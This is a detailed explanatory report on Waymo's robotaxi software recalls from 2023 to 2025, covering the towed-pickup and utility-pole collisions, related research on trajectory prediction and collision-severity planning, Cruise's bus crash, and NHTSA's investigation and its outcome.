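In *ControlledShifts*, Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026) used about 45,000 scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a large collection that researchers use to train and test predictors. They trained four predictors, along with a deliberately naive one that ignored the map and other traffic. In each experiment, they kept back about 15 percent of the scenes for testing. One experiment kept back the scenes with the largest number of irrelevant road users, and the researchers then deleted those road users. Others kept back the scenes with the highest scores for safety relevance, or those with unusual road layouts.

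The average error at the end of the forecast was less than 1 percent higher on a random sample of test scenes than on scenes like those in training. It was 21 percent higher in the test with irrelevant road users, 11 percent higher in the safety-relevant scenes and 13 percent higher on the unusual roads. These averages include the naive predictor. In the safety-relevant scenes, the share of forecasts that came within 0.25 meters of another road user's real path rose by 26 percent.

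These increases are small, but they are averages over thousands of scenes, so a few very large errors would barely change them. The test scenes also came from the same dataset as the training scenes and contained no deliberately odd vehicle poses. Perhaps more relevant to Waymo's problem, Wayformer had the smallest distance errors overall but a higher collision rate than the naive predictor. A predictor can be accurate to within a meter or so on most objects and still make an error that leads to a collision.

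Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues tested heading directly. They had put predictors in a real vehicle and found larger heading errors than they had anticipated, which produced unusable forecasts. To reproduce an extreme case, they took scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset and turned the last recorded heading of each target by 90 degrees, leaving its actual motion alone. The test covered 54,903 vehicles, 6,958 pedestrians and 1,784 cyclists. Each score below is the average distance in meters between the real path and the closest forecast path over eight seconds:

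| Predictor | Correct heading | Heading off by 90° | Off by 90°, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 8.83 | 8.83 | No training needed |
| LSTM (a simple neural network) | 5.16 | 23.45 | 6.30 |
| MotionCNN | 1.39 | 18.74 | 1.46 |
| MultiPath++ | 1.34 | 20.70 | 1.31 |

MultiPath++, the best predictor on ordinary data, did about fifteen times worse with the wrong heading. The constant-velocity predictor was the worst on ordinary data but the best on the altered data, because it did not use the heading.

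The pickup's angle was much smaller than the one in the experiment, 20 degrees rather than 90. Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues also gave the predictors a false heading, while Waymo's perception system may have measured the pickup's heading perfectly. The pickup just wasn't moving in the direction it faced. Even so, the experiment shows that a modern predictor can make a huge error by relying on a misleading heading that the object's recorded track contradicts.

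The last column shows the results after Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues retrained the three neural networks on a mixture of original and altered scenes. The alterations then barely reduced the networks' accuracy. On the original scenes, MotionCNN and the LSTM became about 4 percent less accurate and MultiPath++ slightly more accurate. But the researchers argued that retraining works for a problem engineers have already identified, and that identifying every problem a car could meet on the road is probably not feasible.

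Newer predictors have similar strengths and weaknesses. In *Robust Trajectory Prediction Under Sensing and V2X Noise*, Salehi, Lusvarghi and colleagues (2026) tested five on Argoverse 2, a dataset of about 250,000 driving scenes. They added random errors to the position, speed and heading of each object a car could see, typically one-thousandth of the object's distance from the car. For objects out of sight, they simulated position reports sent by other vehicles, with typical errors of up to 2 meters.

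The predictors remained fairly accurate despite the small errors that a car's own sensors make, but large position errors reduced their accuracy by a factor of up to six. For DeMo++, the most robust of the five, the average distance between the real path and the best of six forecasts was 0.61 meters on clean data, 0.86 meters with sensor errors alone, and 2.46 meters with 2-meter position errors added.

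Salehi and colleagues then compared two remedies on DeMo++ and on the predictor that had degraded most. One was to smooth the noisy measurements with a Kalman filter, a standard method, before feeding them to the predictor. The other was to retrain the predictor on noisy data, which worked much better. Retraining kept errors within about 1.2 times their level on clean data for noise of the kind used in training, and within about 1.5 times when the typical position error rose to 5 meters, well beyond anything in the training data.

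Smoothing would have helped even less with the pickup. A filter removes errors that vary from one moment to the next, because they tend to cancel out. The pickup's heading differed from its direction of motion by the same amount in every measurement, so averaging the measurements would not have reduced the difference.

That same steadiness could have revealed the problem. *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025), another survey, lists new types of road user among the inputs that can fall outside a predictor's training data. One response it describes is to detect such inputs and possibly reject the forecast. The other is to build predictors that stay accurate on them or switch to a fallback. A car could do a simple version of this by comparing its earlier forecasts with the object's actual movement. In the worked example above, a forecast made one second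 earlier would already be about 3.4 meters off, and the next would be off by the same amount in the same direction. After two or three seconds of such errors, the sensible fallback is to slow down and stay behind the object. It is not public whether Waymo's software made such a check in 2023.

### Cruise and the articulated bus

Cruise, another robotaxi company, recalled its software over a vehicle with a joint in the middle before Waymo did. On March 23, 2023, nearly nine months before the Phoenix collisions, a driverless Cruise car in San Francisco ran into the back of an articulated city bus (two sections joined by a flexible connection). Cruise called the crash a fender-bender and said nobody was hurt, according to KSAT's *GM Cruise recalls 300 robotaxis after crash involving bus* (2023).

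Cruise described the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023). The car first detected both sections of the bus as it pulled out from a stop. As the bus moved into the car's lane, the rear section hid the front one. The bus then slowed. Cruise's software inferred that the hidden front section was still moving forward and that the rear section would follow it, so the car braked too late.

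In this case the software did connect the two parts, and the connection caused the error. The car had a clear view of the rear section, which it was about to hit, but relied on a guess about the part it could not see. Treating two objects as joined doesn't guarantee a good forecast. The software also needs the right rule for how one part moves the other, and a way to detect when the visible part isn't moving as that rule predicts.

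*Tracking articulated objects*, a 2022 patent by Das, Dobrev and colleagues that belongs to the robotaxi company Zoox, had already described representing such a vehicle as two segments that rotate around a pivot. The difficulty is partly practical, because modeling the joint takes more computing time. Xu and colleagues found that updating a truck and trailer as a single linked system was around 50 percent slower than using their shortcut, which tracks the two separately and then uses one to correct the other. On about 100,000 samples of large vehicles from Texas highways, the shortcut reduced velocity errors by 19 to 29 percent compared with fully separate tracking, but it increased orientation errors in two of the three situations tested.

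For the pickup, that correction could have made the prediction worse. The formula for a trailer's path uses the trailer's angle to the truck and assumes that its wheels are fixed. Given the pickup's 20-degree angle, the formula would have predicted that the pickup would follow a curve with a radius of about 10 meters, when it was going straight. A cruder rule, that a towed object keeps its position relative to the tow truck, would have worked better on that stretch of road but worse on every bend.

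Cruise's recall report is also more informative than Waymo's. Both companies entered "NR" for the cause, but Cruise used the defect description to explain when the failure occurred, what its software wrongly inferred and how that led to late braking. Waymo described the conditions but said only that its software "incorrectly predicted the future motion" of the towed vehicle. Cruise's earlier report showed that a company could explain the mechanism in a few sentences without publishing its code.

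Cruise traced the fault behind its own crash to a software release from about ten weeks earlier, on January 12, 2023, so a recent change had introduced it. Waymo's recall covered all its driverless software from before the fix. This is weak evidence that Waymo's software had never handled the situation properly, rather than that an update had introduced the fault. Waymo may have included every old release to avoid having to test each one.

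### What is known of Waymo's fix

Waymo has not disclosed what it changed, or whether it changed the predictor at all. It could have retrained a learned component on real or simulated tows, added a rule that favors an object's track over its heading when the two repeatedly differ, or made the planner leave more room around towed vehicles. Any of these changes could have prevented a third collision with the same pickup.

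Waymo first installed the update nine days after the collisions, which is weak evidence that the change was small. A company with Waymo's computing resources could probably retrain a predictor in that time, but it would then have to check that the new version had not become worse in other situations. Cruise updated its fleet in two days, but it knew which recent release had introduced the fault.

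Cruise also claimed more for its repair than Waymo did. Cruise wrote that it had determined the bus scenario "would not recur". Waymo wrote only that it had developed an update to "mitigate the issue", and it did not publish any test results, such as the new software's performance at different steer angles or on a bend. The experiments on retraining suggest that a fix built from examples can also work in somewhat different cases, as it did for Salehi and colleagues when the noise grew from 2 meters to 5. They give much less reason to expect it to work for another kind of towed object, such as the tree that gave another Waymo car trouble in May 2024.

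## May and June 2024: the utility pole, the damage score and the second recall

Late on the morning of May 21, 2024, an empty Waymo car was driving north through an alley in central Phoenix to pick up a passenger. Wooden utility poles lined both sides of the alley at road level, with no curb in front of them. As the car pulled over, its front hit a pole on the right at 8 mph.

12News' *Waymo vehicle involved in Phoenix crash* places the alley near 7th Avenue and Roosevelt Street. The passenger, Jericka Mitchell, was visiting Phoenix and had ordered the ride to try the service. She told the station that she heard the crash while waiting and that the car "never made it to pick us up".

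Waymo's crash report to NHTSA, in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2024), gives the time as 11:47 a.m. It lists clear weather and an engaged automated driving system operating within its operational design domain. The time is more certain than in the December reports because Waymo labeled it "MST", which Phoenix uses all year. Hahne (2024), in *Waymo vehicle crashes 1 week after federal investigation launched into accidents*, cited police who placed the crash slightly later, on Tuesday afternoon.

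Accounts of the damage differ more. The police called it minor, and Waymo's recall report mentions "some damage". ABC17 News' *Waymo recalls driverless cars* described the car as severely damaged and attributed this to Waymo's filings with NHTSA, but neither the crash report nor the recall report calls the damage severe. A tow truck took the car away, so Waymo had to send NHTSA a 5-day report. As in December, the tow is only weak evidence of serious damage.

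The pole was stationary, so this time the speed on the crash form is also the closing speed. At 8 mph, a car has about as much energy as it would gain by falling 65 centimeters. An impact at that speed can easily break a bumper and the sensors near it, but it is unlikely to hurt a passenger wearing a seat belt.

The car also had plenty of room to stop, if it had been trying to. At 8 mph, or about 3.6 meters per second, moderate braking of 3 meters per second squared stops a car in

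$$\frac{v^2}{2a} = \frac{3.6^2}{2\times 3} \approx 2.2\ \text{m}$$

Waymo said the perception system had detected the pole but given it a low damage score. Late detection is an unlikely explanation for the collision, which happened in clear weather near noon. The car could have stopped in time by reacting about three meters before the pole. That distance allows for a quarter-second delay before braking, which would add less than a meter.

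### From the crash to the filing

Waymo began producing map updates on the day of the crash. The company told NHTSA that on May 22 its Field Safety Committee started to oversee the analysis and the work on two remedies. These were new software to improve how the cars responded to poles and similar permanent objects, and a round of map changes that would put a hard road edge between such objects and the drivable surface.

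Waymo installed the new software on its cars between May 29 and June 3. By June 6, every car was using the June 4 map or a later one. *Waymo updates software after robotaxi drives into telephone pole* (Wessling, 2024) reports that Waymo's engineers installed the update at the depot where the cars regularly return for maintenance, not over the air.

On June 5 the Safety Board decided that the old combination of software and map warranted a report. Waymo filed it on Monday, June 10, three working days later. The whole process took much less time than the recall over the towed pickup:

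| Days after the crash | Towed pickup | Utility pole |
|---|---|---|
| First cars get new software | 9 | 8 |
| Last car gets the full remedy | 32 | 16 |
| Safety Board decides to report | 58 | 15 |
| Waymo files the recall report | 64 | 20 |

The engineers were only a day quicker to start installing a fix the second time. Most of the difference in timing came from how long Waymo took to decide that it had a safety defect. In February, the Safety Board made that decision almost four weeks after the last car had been updated, following five conversations with NHTSA. In June, it did so a day before the last cars received their new map, and Waymo's chronology lists no conversations with the agency.

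Waymo did not explain the change of pace. It had already been through one recall, and a clear collision with a fixed object left less room for dispute than a towing arrangement it considered exceptionally rare. NHTSA was also paying closer attention. Hahne noted that the agency had opened an investigation into Waymo's driving a week before the crash. Any of these factors would have made it harder to handle the pole collision with an ordinary software update.

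The recall covered 672 driving systems, up from 444 in February. ABC News' *Waymo recalls more than 600 self-driving vehicles for software, map updates* reported that this was the entire fleet. As in February, Waymo included every software release before the fix, so the filing doesn't show whether the low damage score was an old fault or a recent one.

In a new step, Waymo recalled a map as well as software. The filing listed the "5th Generation ADS map" as a separate defective component.

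NHTSA acknowledged the recall on June 12, in a letter with the same subject line as February's, "ADS Software Error May Cause Crash". The agency's summary again omitted the conditions Waymo attached to the defect. It described cars that "could fail to avoid a pole or similar object", which could mean any pole on any street. The agency mentioned the new software in its description of the remedy, but not the new map.

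### Four conditions for a collision

Waymo's description of the defect is much narrower. A collision could occur if the car came upon a pole or "pole-like permanent object" and four things were true together:

| Condition | In the alley | What the remedy changes |
|---|---|---|
| The object is within the boundaries of the road, and the map has no hard road edge between it and the drivable surface | The poles stood level with the road | The new map adds the line |
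| Perception gives the object a low damage score | Waymo has not published the score | The new software probably raises it |
| The object is in the car's intended path | The car was pulling over | Nothing directly, but the new line should keep the path away from the pole |
| Nothing else near the object would make the car react and steer clear | Presumably the pole stood alone | Nothing |

Most city poles stand behind a curb, where a hard road edge in the map can protect them whatever their damage score. The alley had no curb to map. Wessling described yellow stripes along both sides that showed vehicles where to drive, but a car can cross paint when it needs to, as it may well when pulling over in an alley. Without a hard road edge, the planner could treat the ground around the pole as a place to stop.

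The stripes may also explain why pulling over was dangerous. A car driving straight through the alley would normally stay in the marked path and pass the poles at the side, but a car pulling over would move toward the edge, where the poles were. Accounts of the exact layout vary, and The Drive's *Waymo recalls robotaxis to give telephone poles a higher damage score* puts the poles within the yellow lines, but they agree that the car could reach a pole without climbing a curb.

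Waymo gave the pullover only as an example of how a pole might end up in the car's path, and none of the four conditions involves speed, so the defect as described was not limited to parking speeds. If a car had met all four conditions at 25 mph, for example while moving aside for an oncoming truck on a street with a pole at the edge of the pavement, the impact would have had almost ten times the energy of the actual collision. Waymo's cars may seldom have planned such a path.

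Because of the last condition, a trash can next to the pole would have kept the car away from the pole, since the planner would have avoided the trash can. A Waymo car could therefore drive past thousands of poles, and even pull over near some of them, without its software treating a pole as something to avoid. This makes a long record of not hitting poles weak evidence that the software treated poles correctly. The same caution applies to the 6.1 million miles that Schwall and colleagues examined in 2020, in which Waymo's cars, running earlier software, hit no fixed object.

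A collision needed all four conditions, so either remedy alone should have prevented this one. Waymo still had good reason to use both. The car depends on its damage score when a pole is missing from the map, either because a utility company installed it recently or because the mapping process missed it. The map line helps when perception misjudges a pole that is mapped correctly.

The map update fairly clearly removes the first condition, because Waymo explicitly described the new line. The software remedy is less certain, because Waymo wrote in the recall report only that it would improve the system's response to poles. Wessling, citing Waymo, wrote that the update corrected the error that gave the pole a low score, and The Drive wrote that it gave telephone poles a higher score. That is the natural reading, though Waymo could also have programmed the planner to avoid permanent poles regardless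 of their score.

### Why a car would rate objects by the harm of hitting them

A rule to avoid every object would have prevented the collision with the pole, but a car that brakes for every bag and leaf risks being hit from behind. Waymo had been working on this problem for years. *Determining Drivability of Objects for Autonomous Vehicles* (Ferguson, Wendel and colleagues, 2018), a Waymo patent application first filed in 2016, explains that self-driving cars often stopped abruptly or swerved for things they could have driven over.

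Road debris is too varied for a simple list. In a post about searching its driving logs, Waymo (2020) gave the examples of a plastic bag, a tire scrap, a cardboard box and a lost pair of pants. The company wanted software that could also handle objects its cars had never seen before.

Ferguson and colleagues propose sorting objects by whether the car can drive over them without damage. Before making that judgment, their system excludes anything the stored map already identifies, anything away from the car's path, and all vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians, which the car should never drive over. It also excludes objects about as tall as the bumper or taller, and objects with jagged or sharp shapes.

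A learned classifier then assesses the remaining objects by measurements such as size, shape, density and texture. In the fuller version, it labels each object as safe to drive over, safe if it passes between the wheels, unsafe, or unsafe but likely to move away by itself, like a squirrel. Each label has a confidence value. In the application's example figures, the car drives over an object only if the confidence that this is safe is at least about 90 percent, or about 80 percent if the object would pass between the wheels. The car can also slow down gradually when the classification is uncertain, and take account of a vehicle following closely behind.

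The training examples can come from watching traffic. The system labels an object drivable if a vehicle drives over it, and not drivable if vehicles slow down or steer around it. This works well for bags and bricks, which lie in the lane where drivers have to choose whether to drive over them, but it would work poorly for utility poles. Poles are almost never in drivers' way, so a system that learned only from such encounters would collect very few examples of drivers avoiding one.

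The system Ferguson and colleagues describe, though, would not have needed those examples. A utility pole is far taller than a bumper, so the height check would have ruled out driving over it before the classifier ran. Either the 2024 software did not include that check, or the damage score worked in some other way. The patent application, almost eight years old by the time of the crash, shows what the company had thought of but not what it installed in its cars.

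The application suggests how a pole could be rated like debris. The map covers permanent features, and the classifier covers things the map leaves out. A permanent object missing from the map is therefore grouped with bags and boxes. The height check in the 2016 design would have caught it. Waymo's four conditions describe a system divided in a similar way, in which the damage score mattered only where the map had no line.

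Other researchers rate objects by harm for a different purpose, to choose the least bad collision when the car can't avoid all of them. Another patent application, *Post Collision Analysis-Based Vehicle Action Optimization for Autonomous Driving Vehicles* (Zhu, Jiang and Kong, 2019), describes calculating a collision cost, which represents the potential damage, for each surrounding vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or static obstacle once a crash is inevitable.

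Wang and Gerdts (2024), in *Path Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Minimal Collision Severity*, worked out such a method in full and tested it in simulation. They compute the severity of a collision as

$$\text{severity} = C \times V_r \times f$$

where $C$ is a fixed value for the type of object, $V_r$ is the speed of the car relative to the object, and $f$ is a number between 0 and 1 for how likely the object is to occupy a given spot. In their first set of values, $C$ is 40 for a pedestrian, 30 for a bus, 20 for a car, and 10 for a bus station or a building.

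Wang and Gerdts simulated a car approaching an intersection at 10 meters per second, with a stopped car in its lane about two seconds ahead and pedestrians to one side. When two parked cars stood on the other side, the simulated car steered into one of them. When Wang and Gerdts replaced the parked cars with four pedestrians, it kept farther away from that side. They then supposed that one of the pedestrians near the lane was a small child and raised that pedestrian's value from 40 to 200, changing nothing else. The car took a different path and went around the child on the opposite side.

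Wang and Gerdts acknowledge that there are no exact rules for setting these numbers, and suggest that a commission of experts should set them on ethical and legal grounds. Buildings have the lowest value in their table, presumably because a slow collision does a building little harm. That choice could go wrong elsewhere, because a building is among the worst things for the car and its passengers to hit. A utility pole would likewise score low if rated by the harm done to it, but high if rated by the harm to the car. Waymo has not defined which kind of harm its damage score measures.

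Waymo also hasn't explained whether the score depends on speed, as severity does in Wang and Gerdts's formula. If it does, a low score at 8 mph might be partly accurate, since the crash did only some damage. But Waymo wrote in the recall report that the perception system assigned the score to the object, which suggests that the score rated the pole itself rather than a particular impact.

A low rating would not have caused this crash in Wang and Gerdts's system. Their planner first finds the paths with the least severe collisions, then picks the one that needs the least steering. It therefore chooses any available path that misses everything over one that hits even the lowest-rated object. The Waymo car almost certainly could have stopped, since it had the whole alley to do so. For the low score to matter, Waymo's planner must have either ignored objects below some score or weighed the harm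 of hitting them against other goals, such as stopping somewhere convenient.

### A worked example of the damage score

Waymo has not published the formula that connects its damage score to the car's path. An invented one shows how the trade could work. Suppose that the planner multiplies the probability $p$ that the car will touch an object by the object's damage score $s$, and compares the result with the cost $c$ of doing something else. Here the alternative is to stop farther along the alley, which means a short delay and a longer walk for the passenger. The planner keeps its original path if

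$$p \times s < c$$

Let the probability of contact be 0.9 and the cost of stopping elsewhere be 5. If the pole has a score of 2, the expected damage is $0.9 \times 2 = 1.8$. That is less than 5, so the car drives on and very probably hits the pole. If the pole has a score of 1,000, the expected damage is 900, and the car stops somewhere else. The decision changes where the two sides are equal, at

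$$s = \frac{c}{p} = \frac{5}{0.9} \approx 5.6$$

In this example, better sensors would not have prevented the collision, because the car could have hit the pole even with a perfect forecast. A probability cannot exceed 1, so a damage score of 2 limits the expected damage to 2, even when the car is certain that it will hit the pole. Repeating the calculation as the car gets closer would make contact more certain but would not change the decision. In December, by contrast, the cars seem to have acted on a wrong forecast, which better use of the pickup's track could have corrected.

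The example also suggests that the error was large. If the right score for a pole is 1,000, the planner would avoid it just as firmly at 500 or 100. The car would drive on only if the score were too low by a factor of about 180. These numbers are invented, but on any scale that puts poles far above bags and leaves, small errors would do no harm, because a pole's score would have to fall into the range for harmless objects.

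The planner could also have set the penalty for stopping elsewhere too high. If it had given the short delay a penalty of 1 instead of 5, it would have avoided even a pole with a damage score of 2. Waymo mentioned only the damage score, but whether a score is low enough to cause a collision depends on the penalty the planner compares it with.

With two additions, the same formula covers all four of Waymo's conditions. Let the planner add up the expected damage from every object $i$ near its path, and let $E$ be a penalty for crossing a hard road edge. The car keeps to its path if

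$$\sum_i p_i s_i + E < c$$

| Situation | Total on the left | Result when $c = 5$ |
|---|---|---|
| Pole with a score of 2, no line in the map | 1.8 | Drives on and probably hits the pole |
| Pole with a score of 1,000, no line | 900 | Stops elsewhere |
| Pole with a score of 2, line with a penalty of 1,000 | 1,001.8 | Stops elsewhere |
| Pole with a score of 2, no line, trash can with a score of 50 and a contact probability of 0.8 | 41.8 | Stops elsewhere |

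The missing line, the low score and the absence of other objects keep the total small enough for the car to continue, and it hits the pole because the pole is in its intended path. A real planner might forbid crossing a hard road edge instead of adding a penalty for it, which would make the line a stronger safeguard.

### Koopman's account of the fault

Philip Koopman, an engineer who specializes in automated vehicle safety, concluded from Waymo's recall report that the car saw the pole and correctly identified it as a utility pole, but a value somewhere in the software marked all utility poles as acceptable to hit, not just the one in the alley. Koopman also argues that the map was correct, because the whole surface of the alley was drivable apart from an occasional pole. On this view, the new map line is only a workaround for the software fault.

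The recall report supports part of the claim that the car recognized the pole. The car must have detected something, because perception cannot score an object it has not detected. But the phrase "pole or pole-like permanent object" is Waymo's description of what the car hit, written afterwards by people who knew what it was, and it does not establish how the software classified the object. If perception had labeled the pole as a clump of tall weeds, for example, it might have given it a low score that was reasonable for weeds. Koopman's inference that the car recognized the pole correctly is plausible, since a wooden pole in daylight is easy to identify and Waymo did not list misidentification among its conditions.

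The claim about all poles everywhere goes further beyond the report. Waymo listed the low damage score as a separate necessary condition for a collision, which it would hardly have needed to do if every pole had a low score. Read literally, the report implies that only some poles had low scores. This is weak evidence against the claim, because a company describing a defect has every reason to list each contributing factor, including one that was always present. The remedy is some evidence for the claim, because Waymo changed how its cars respond to poles in general, as one would expect if the fault was general. The Drive's account of an upgrade for telephone poles also fits Koopman's reading, but it may be only another interpretation of the same filing.

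The difference affects how much risk the cars faced before the recall. Suppose, for illustration, that the map lacked a needed line at one pole in 100. If perception also misjudged one pole in 100, and the two errors were unrelated, only one pole in 10,000 would have lacked both safeguards. If perception gave every pole a low score, the figure would be one in 100, because the map would have been the only working safeguard. A collision would still have required a car to steer toward such a pole with nothing else around it. But on Koopman's reading, Waymo had been relying on its map to protect its cars from a fault it did not know about, which makes it much harder to explain how that fault got through review and testing.

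Waymo's report conflicts most directly with the claim that the map had no errors. Waymo wrote that the map work was meant to ensure that "the map meets Waymo specifications" near poles by including a hard road edge. This plainly implies that the old map did not meet them. A Waymo spokesperson also told Wessling that the recall addressed "a mapping and software issue".

The two positions are closer than they look because Koopman and Waymo judge the map by different standards. Koopman compares the map with the ground, while Waymo compares it with its own rules for drawing maps. The map was accurate by Koopman's standard, since a car could drive on the pavement between the poles and right up to them. If Waymo's rules called for a line in front of any pole that a car could reach, the map was wrong by Waymo's standard because it lacked that line. The report leaves open when Waymo wrote the rule.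 If the rule existed before May 21, a person or program had failed to follow it in this alley. If Waymo added it afterwards, the old map had met every specification in force at the time, and Koopman's description would be the better one.

Koopman has a stronger case for calling the map change a workaround, at least with respect to the cause of the crash. A driverless car has to avoid solid objects that aren't on its map, such as fallen trees and cargo dropped by trucks. Drawing a line around each known pole doesn't help with those, and the lines have to be accurate and stay accurate as utility companies move their poles. If Waymo had changed only the map, the software could still have let a car hit a pole that lacked a line. But "only a workaround" understates the line's value as a second safeguard. The line doesn't depend on the software's judgment of what an object is or how much damage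 it would do, so it still works when that judgment is wrong.

Koopman also suggested how the score came to be wrong, which he labeled as speculation. The software may contain a table that lists whether each type of object is acceptable to hit, and a person, perhaps with help from a program, may have filled in the entry for utility poles incorrectly. One wrong entry can move a whole class of objects from one end of the scale to the other, which would explain why the score was so far off. Wang and Gerdts's planner uses such a table, with one value for each type of object.

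A learned score could fail just as badly. If Waymo trained its system partly on how drivers react to objects in the road, as Ferguson and colleagues proposed, it might have had too few examples of poles to score them reliably. The speed of the repair doesn't show which explanation is right. Eight days is enough time to correct a table entry and check the result, but Waymo had also produced new software within nine days of the towing collisions, when the fault was in a forecast. The two causes would call for different precautions. A person can read through a table of object types in an afternoon and notice that utility poles are listed in the wrong place, but with a learned score, someone would have to think of testing the system with a pole in the car's path.

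## The federal investigation and the recalls that followed, 2024 to 2026

On May 13, 2024, eight days before a Waymo car hit the utility pole, NHTSA opened an investigation into the company's fifth-generation ADS. The case, PE24016, was a preliminary evaluation, the first formal stage of a defect investigation. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2024), the opening notice, lists 22 incidents, including 17 collisions, and no injuries.

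NHTSA learned of all the collisions from Waymo's crash reports. Waymo's cars had hit gates, chains and parked vehicles, among other things. The agency found the other five incidents in public sources. These included cars driving in opposing lanes with oncoming traffic nearby and cars entering construction zones.

Neither collision with the towed pickup is on the list. NHTSA did not explain why, but it was looking for collisions in which Waymo's car was "the sole vehicle operated", and someone was driving the tow truck. The agency had also settled the matter with Waymo in the February recall. An oversight is unlikely, because the two towed-truck reports, numbered 30270-6878 and 30270-7013 in Platform Aeronaut's copies, fall between reports that are on the list (30270-6838, 30270-6981 and 30270-7048).

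### Thirty-one incidents and two letters

Ten days later NHTSA sent Waymo its first questions in a letter, *Information Request ID PE24016-1* (2024), which added nine incidents for a total of 31. Three of the additions come from crash reports and six from online posts and videos. The last is the collision with the utility pole, which happened two days before the letter. NHTSA did not yet have a crash report number for it, so it linked to a YouTube video.

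The agency wrote that several of the collisions involved "clearly visible objects that a competent driver would be expected to avoid". It added that some incidents happened near pedestrians and other road users.

For each incident, NHTSA asked Waymo to briefly explain the decisions that led to it and to supply video starting at least 30 seconds beforehand. It also asked for a reconstruction showing the car's planned path and where the software predicted other road users would go. If that did not fully explain the car's behavior, Waymo had to add views of whatever else in perception or planning had influenced it. A complete answer about the pole collision would have shown how the damage score affected the car's path, so NHTSA's staff probably know much more about that collision than the public does.

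Waymo filed the pole recall on June 10, the day before its answer to the agency's letter was due. The timing may be a coincidence, since the Safety Board's decision on June 5 meant that Waymo had to file by June 12 anyway. But the letter is another possible reason Waymo reached that decision so much faster than it had in February. Waymo would soon have to explain the collision to the agency in detail, and an incomplete answer could have cost it up to $27,168 a day.

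On June 11 NHTSA sent a second, much broader letter, *Information Request ID PE24016-2* (2024). The agency asked for every similar incident since July 2021 that Waymo knew of, including any collision with a stationary object that could have caused damage, any wrong response to a traffic control device, and any probable violation of traffic law. It also requested the cars' monthly mileage with and without a human supervisor, which would allow it to calculate how often such incidents happened.

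Waymo also had to describe every related design change since March 2020 and its process for deciding when to ground the fleet. According to MLex's *Waymo asked for more information in US traffic agency investigation* (2024), the company had until August 6 to reply.

### The towed tree

In one of the incidents NHTSA added in May, a Waymo car in Phoenix repeatedly left its lane while following a towed tree. This happened on May 13, the day the investigation opened, five months after the collisions with the pickup and four months after Waymo finished installing the software meant to prevent another such collision. NHTSA's entry is one line long and links to an Instagram video.

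NHTSA seems to have suspected a general weakness in Waymo's system. In its June letter, the agency asked how the system "accounts for objects that are normally stationary, but are detected as moving" and gave objects towed in a trailer as an example.

Such an object could make a car weave. A tree in the road has usually fallen there, and the right response is to drive around it. If a car were following a moving tree at 25 mph, 20 meters behind, and its software predicted that the tree would stay where it was, the software would calculate that the car would reach the tree in under two seconds. The planner would then start to steer the car out of its lane. A moment later, the tree would still be 20 meters ahead. If the planner then canceled the maneuver, returned the car to its lane and made the same prediction again, the car would leave its lane repeatedly.

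There are more innocent explanations. Branches may have stuck out past the sides of the trailer, and the car may have moved over to avoid them, as a careful human driver might. Twigs and leaves blowing off the tree could also have made the car swerve.

If the software did expect the tree to stay put, the fault was closely related to the one in December. The pickup was not moving in the direction its heading implied, and the tree was moving even though trees normally don't. In both cases, the object's recent track was a better guide, and a prediction that assumed constant velocity would have been nearly right. A general rule to trust an object's track when other cues keep contradicting it should have helped with both. The tree is some evidence that Waymo's December update was narrower than that, perhaps covering only towed vehicles.

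The evidence is weak, because a better motion forecast would not have stopped a car from swerving around branches. Waymo had also never claimed that the update addressed anything beyond the towed-vehicle problem. The car did not hit the tree, so its software was at least treating it as something to avoid, although a car that keeps leaving its lane can endanger other people.

Waymo's answer about normally stationary objects does not appear to be public. It may also contain the best description of the December update, since Waymo had to list every design change related to the tree incident. Companies can ask NHTSA to keep such material confidential, and even a published answer may not be informative. In the public copy of its response to a later investigation, PE26001, Waymo reproduced NHTSA's request for the number of complaints, crashes and legal claims, but the space for its answer is blank.

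### Sixteen collisions with chains and gates

In May 2025 Waymo recalled the software on 1,212 driving systems because its cars had been hitting chains, gates and similar barriers. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covers 16 collisions, none of which hurt anyone. NHTSA had cited seven in its letter of May 23, 2024, the earliest from December 2022. Waymo told the agency about nine more, which happened between February and December 2024.

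Waymo attributed some of the 16 collisions to "the manner in which the object was detected" and others to how the ADS responded after detecting it. It did not say how many had each cause.

A chain across a driveway may be hard to detect because it is thin and most of a lidar's pulses will pass above or below it. Even when the perception system detects the chain, it may misjudge how far the chain extends and perceive a gap that isn't there. Either fault would differ from the one in the alley, where the system had detected a thick wooden pole.

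A failure to respond correctly to a detected object is much closer to the pole collision, in which the system also detected a solid object and the car drove into it anyway. Waymo did not mention damage scores in the 2025 report, so the software may have failed in another way. For example, it could have predicted that a gate would open.

The pole remedy did not solve the whole problem. Waymo had finished installing it by June 6, 2024, but the last of the 16 collisions happened on December 11. Waymo intended the update to improve the response to poles and similar permanent objects, which may not have included gates or chains.

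Waymo began installing the software that addressed chains and gates on November 7, 2024, and finished on December 26. The December 11 collision happened during the rollout, so the car involved may have had the old or the new version. Waymo claimed only that the new release had "significantly reduced the likelihood" of such collisions.

Waymo took far longer to call this problem a defect than it had with the pole. On May 1, 2025, its Safety Board decided to recall the software, over four months after the last car had been updated and more than two years after the first collision that NHTSA cited. The company had decided on the earlier recall 15 days after a single collision with a pole.

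Waymo wrote that it had identified chains and gates as "an area for improvement" through its internal safety processes before the investigation began, and that updates were in progress. This was good engineering, but it also suggests that the company had been treating a repeated failure as ordinary development work that it could finish without filing a report. Under NHTSA's 2016 guidance, more than a trivial number of failures can establish a defect. It is unclear whether Waymo would have filed the recall if the agency had not been asking about these collisions.

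During the investigation, Waymo also discussed with NHTSA how to evaluate the "comparative risk" of automated vehicles. Waymo generally compares its cars' crash rates with those of human drivers, whereas NHTSA's remark about a competent driver concerns what the car should have done in a particular situation. The two tests can lead to different conclusions. People often hit fixed objects, so 16 minor collisions with barriers in two years might compare well with a human record.

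However, human drivers often hit such things because they are drunk, tired, distracted or going too fast, and one driver's lapse does not make other drivers more likely to make the same mistake. A fault in Waymo's software is present in every car until the company fixes it. NHTSA's approach also fits recall law better, because a recall concerns a specific defect rather than a vehicle's average safety.

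### How the investigation ended

NHTSA closed the investigation on July 25, 2025, after 14 months, and took no further action. *US closes probe into Waymo self-driving collisions, unexpected behavior* (Shepardson, 2025) reports that the agency cited its analysis of the available data and two recalls, one over the utility pole collision and one over collisions with chains and gates. Waymo said it was pleased with the outcome.

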